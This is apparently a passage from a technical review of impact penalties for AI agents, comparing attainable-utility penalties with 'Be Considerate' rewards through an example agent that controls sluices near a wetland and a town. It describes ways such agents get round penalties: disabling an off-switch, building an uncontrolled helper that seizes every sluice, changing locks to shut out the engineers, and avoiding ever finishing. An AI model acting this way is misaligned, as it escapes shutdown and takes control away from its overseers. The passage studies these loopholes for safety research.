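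That result also depended on simulating the future. Suppose an auxiliary goal pays 1 for each step on which the agent is still running, and the agent can disable the switch now or at the next step. With γ = 0.996, disabling it now is worth 250 under this goal and waiting is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1. Simulating the future compares staying on with being off, which gives a penalty of 250. Turner's model-free agent compared only disabling the switch now with waiting one step, and it disabled the switch.

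Counting gains also hinders an agent that would create something useful, as Krakovna and colleagues note in the 2018 paper. And an agent may escape this part of the penalty by building a helper. Naiff and Goel review an argument that relies on these measures being *indexical*, meaning that they refer to what this particular agent could do. If the agent builds a second program and doesn't control it when it starts, the program's abilities are not the agent's. The helper could take over every sluice in the valley without changing the agent's own attainable rewards. For this to work, building the helper must not itself incur much of a penalty, but Naiff and Goel report that such restrictions are loose.

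The part of the penalty that concerns losses is harder to avoid. If the helper drains the wetland, the agent can no longer pursue the goal that depends on it, so the agent incurs the penalty as long as it can foresee what the helper will do. The penalty therefore protects the wetland better than it limits the agent's power.

### What the agent could do and what people could do

The most serious objection to attainable utility penalties is that they measure the agent's own options as a stand-in for everyone's. This is a problem even when the agent has no helpers. Suppose the agent changes the locks so that only it can operate the sluices. It can pursue every auxiliary goal as well as before, so it receives no penalty, even though the engineers can no longer protect the wetland.

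The gap is widest for harm that the agent could undo but doesn't. Suppose it shuts the sluice that supplies a town, and could reopen it the next day. One of the ten auxiliary goals gives a reward of 1 for each day on which the town has water. Shutting the sluice lowers the attainable reward for that goal from 100 to 99, so the penalty is 0.1λ. The sluice then stays shut if the agent does nothing, so under the stepwise baseline there is no further penalty for leaving it shut. The agent can leave the town dry for 30 years for a total penalty of 0.1λ, a hundredth of the penalty for draining the wetland. With an inaction baseline from the start, the penalty would be 0.1λ every day, or 10λ in total.

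Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make other people's prospects part of the agent's reward. They contrast this with earlier work on side effects, which considers only the agent's own future abilities. In their basic setting, the agent finishes its task and other agents then act in the world it leaves behind. The agent doesn't need to know who they are. It has a list of possible value functions V, each giving the reward that others could expect from a given state, and a probability P(V) for each. When it ends in state *s*, it receives, in addition to α₁ times its own reward,

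γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s).

The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and the others' prospects count. This formula also rewards improvements, so the agent has a reason to help people as well as avoid harming them. A variant that discourages harm without encouraging help replaces V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. One person's gain then can't offset another's loss, but the agent may still do harm and make up for it under any single value function.

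The paper also considers the worst case, which replaces the average with the lowest V(s) on the list. This can be less cautious than the average, because it depends on how low the values are and not on how much the agent reduces them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that fishermen use the wetland, which is worth 100 to them intact and 20 drained, and a 90% chance that nobody uses it and its value is 0 either way. Draining it would give the agent a reward of 5 before it leaves. With the average and both coefficients at 1, draining lowers the average by about 8, which outweighs the reward, so the agent leaves the wetland alone. With the worst case, the lowest value is 0 whether or not the wetland is drained, so the agent drains it. The worst case works well if every value function on the list depends on the wetland.

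The agent's effect on the future counts toward its reward only when it finishes, so it may prefer never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if some policy is certain to finish, every step has a negative reward and there is no discounting. The station's agent earns a reward of 0.5 a day, so the proof does not apply to it.

Another version directly rewards the agent for leaving the world in a state where other people can still use their skills. It treats these skills as *options*, the reinforcement learning term for packaged skills that an agent can start only in certain states. At the station, the agent would lose this reward if it changed the locks, even though its own abilities would be unaffected.

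Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also treat the case in which everyone acts at once. In one example, an agent in a workshop carries an axe around all day after it no longer needs it, so nobody else can use it. Nothing irreversible has happened, and the agent's own abilities are intact. To prevent this, they give the agent, at each step, a share of the reward it believes the others receive. In case A, with α₁ = 1, the agent gains 0.1 a day by draining the wetland and loses 0.8α₂, so it leaves the wetland alone if α₂ is above 0.125. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone uses the wetland, α₂ must exceed 1.25. This calculation also covers the town without water, since the agent shares the loss on every day the sluice stays shut.

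Their proposal assumes that the other agents follow fixed policies and that the agent's list of possible value functions or rewards is close to the truth. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) avoids the list by having the agent project onto others the kinds of reward it receives, and describes this approach as a likely complement to impact penalties. An agent whose reward comes only from pumping would learn little about fishermen this way. The list also does not help if none of its value functions includes the wetland, because the agent then receives no penalty for draining it, just as when no auxiliary goal needs the wetland.
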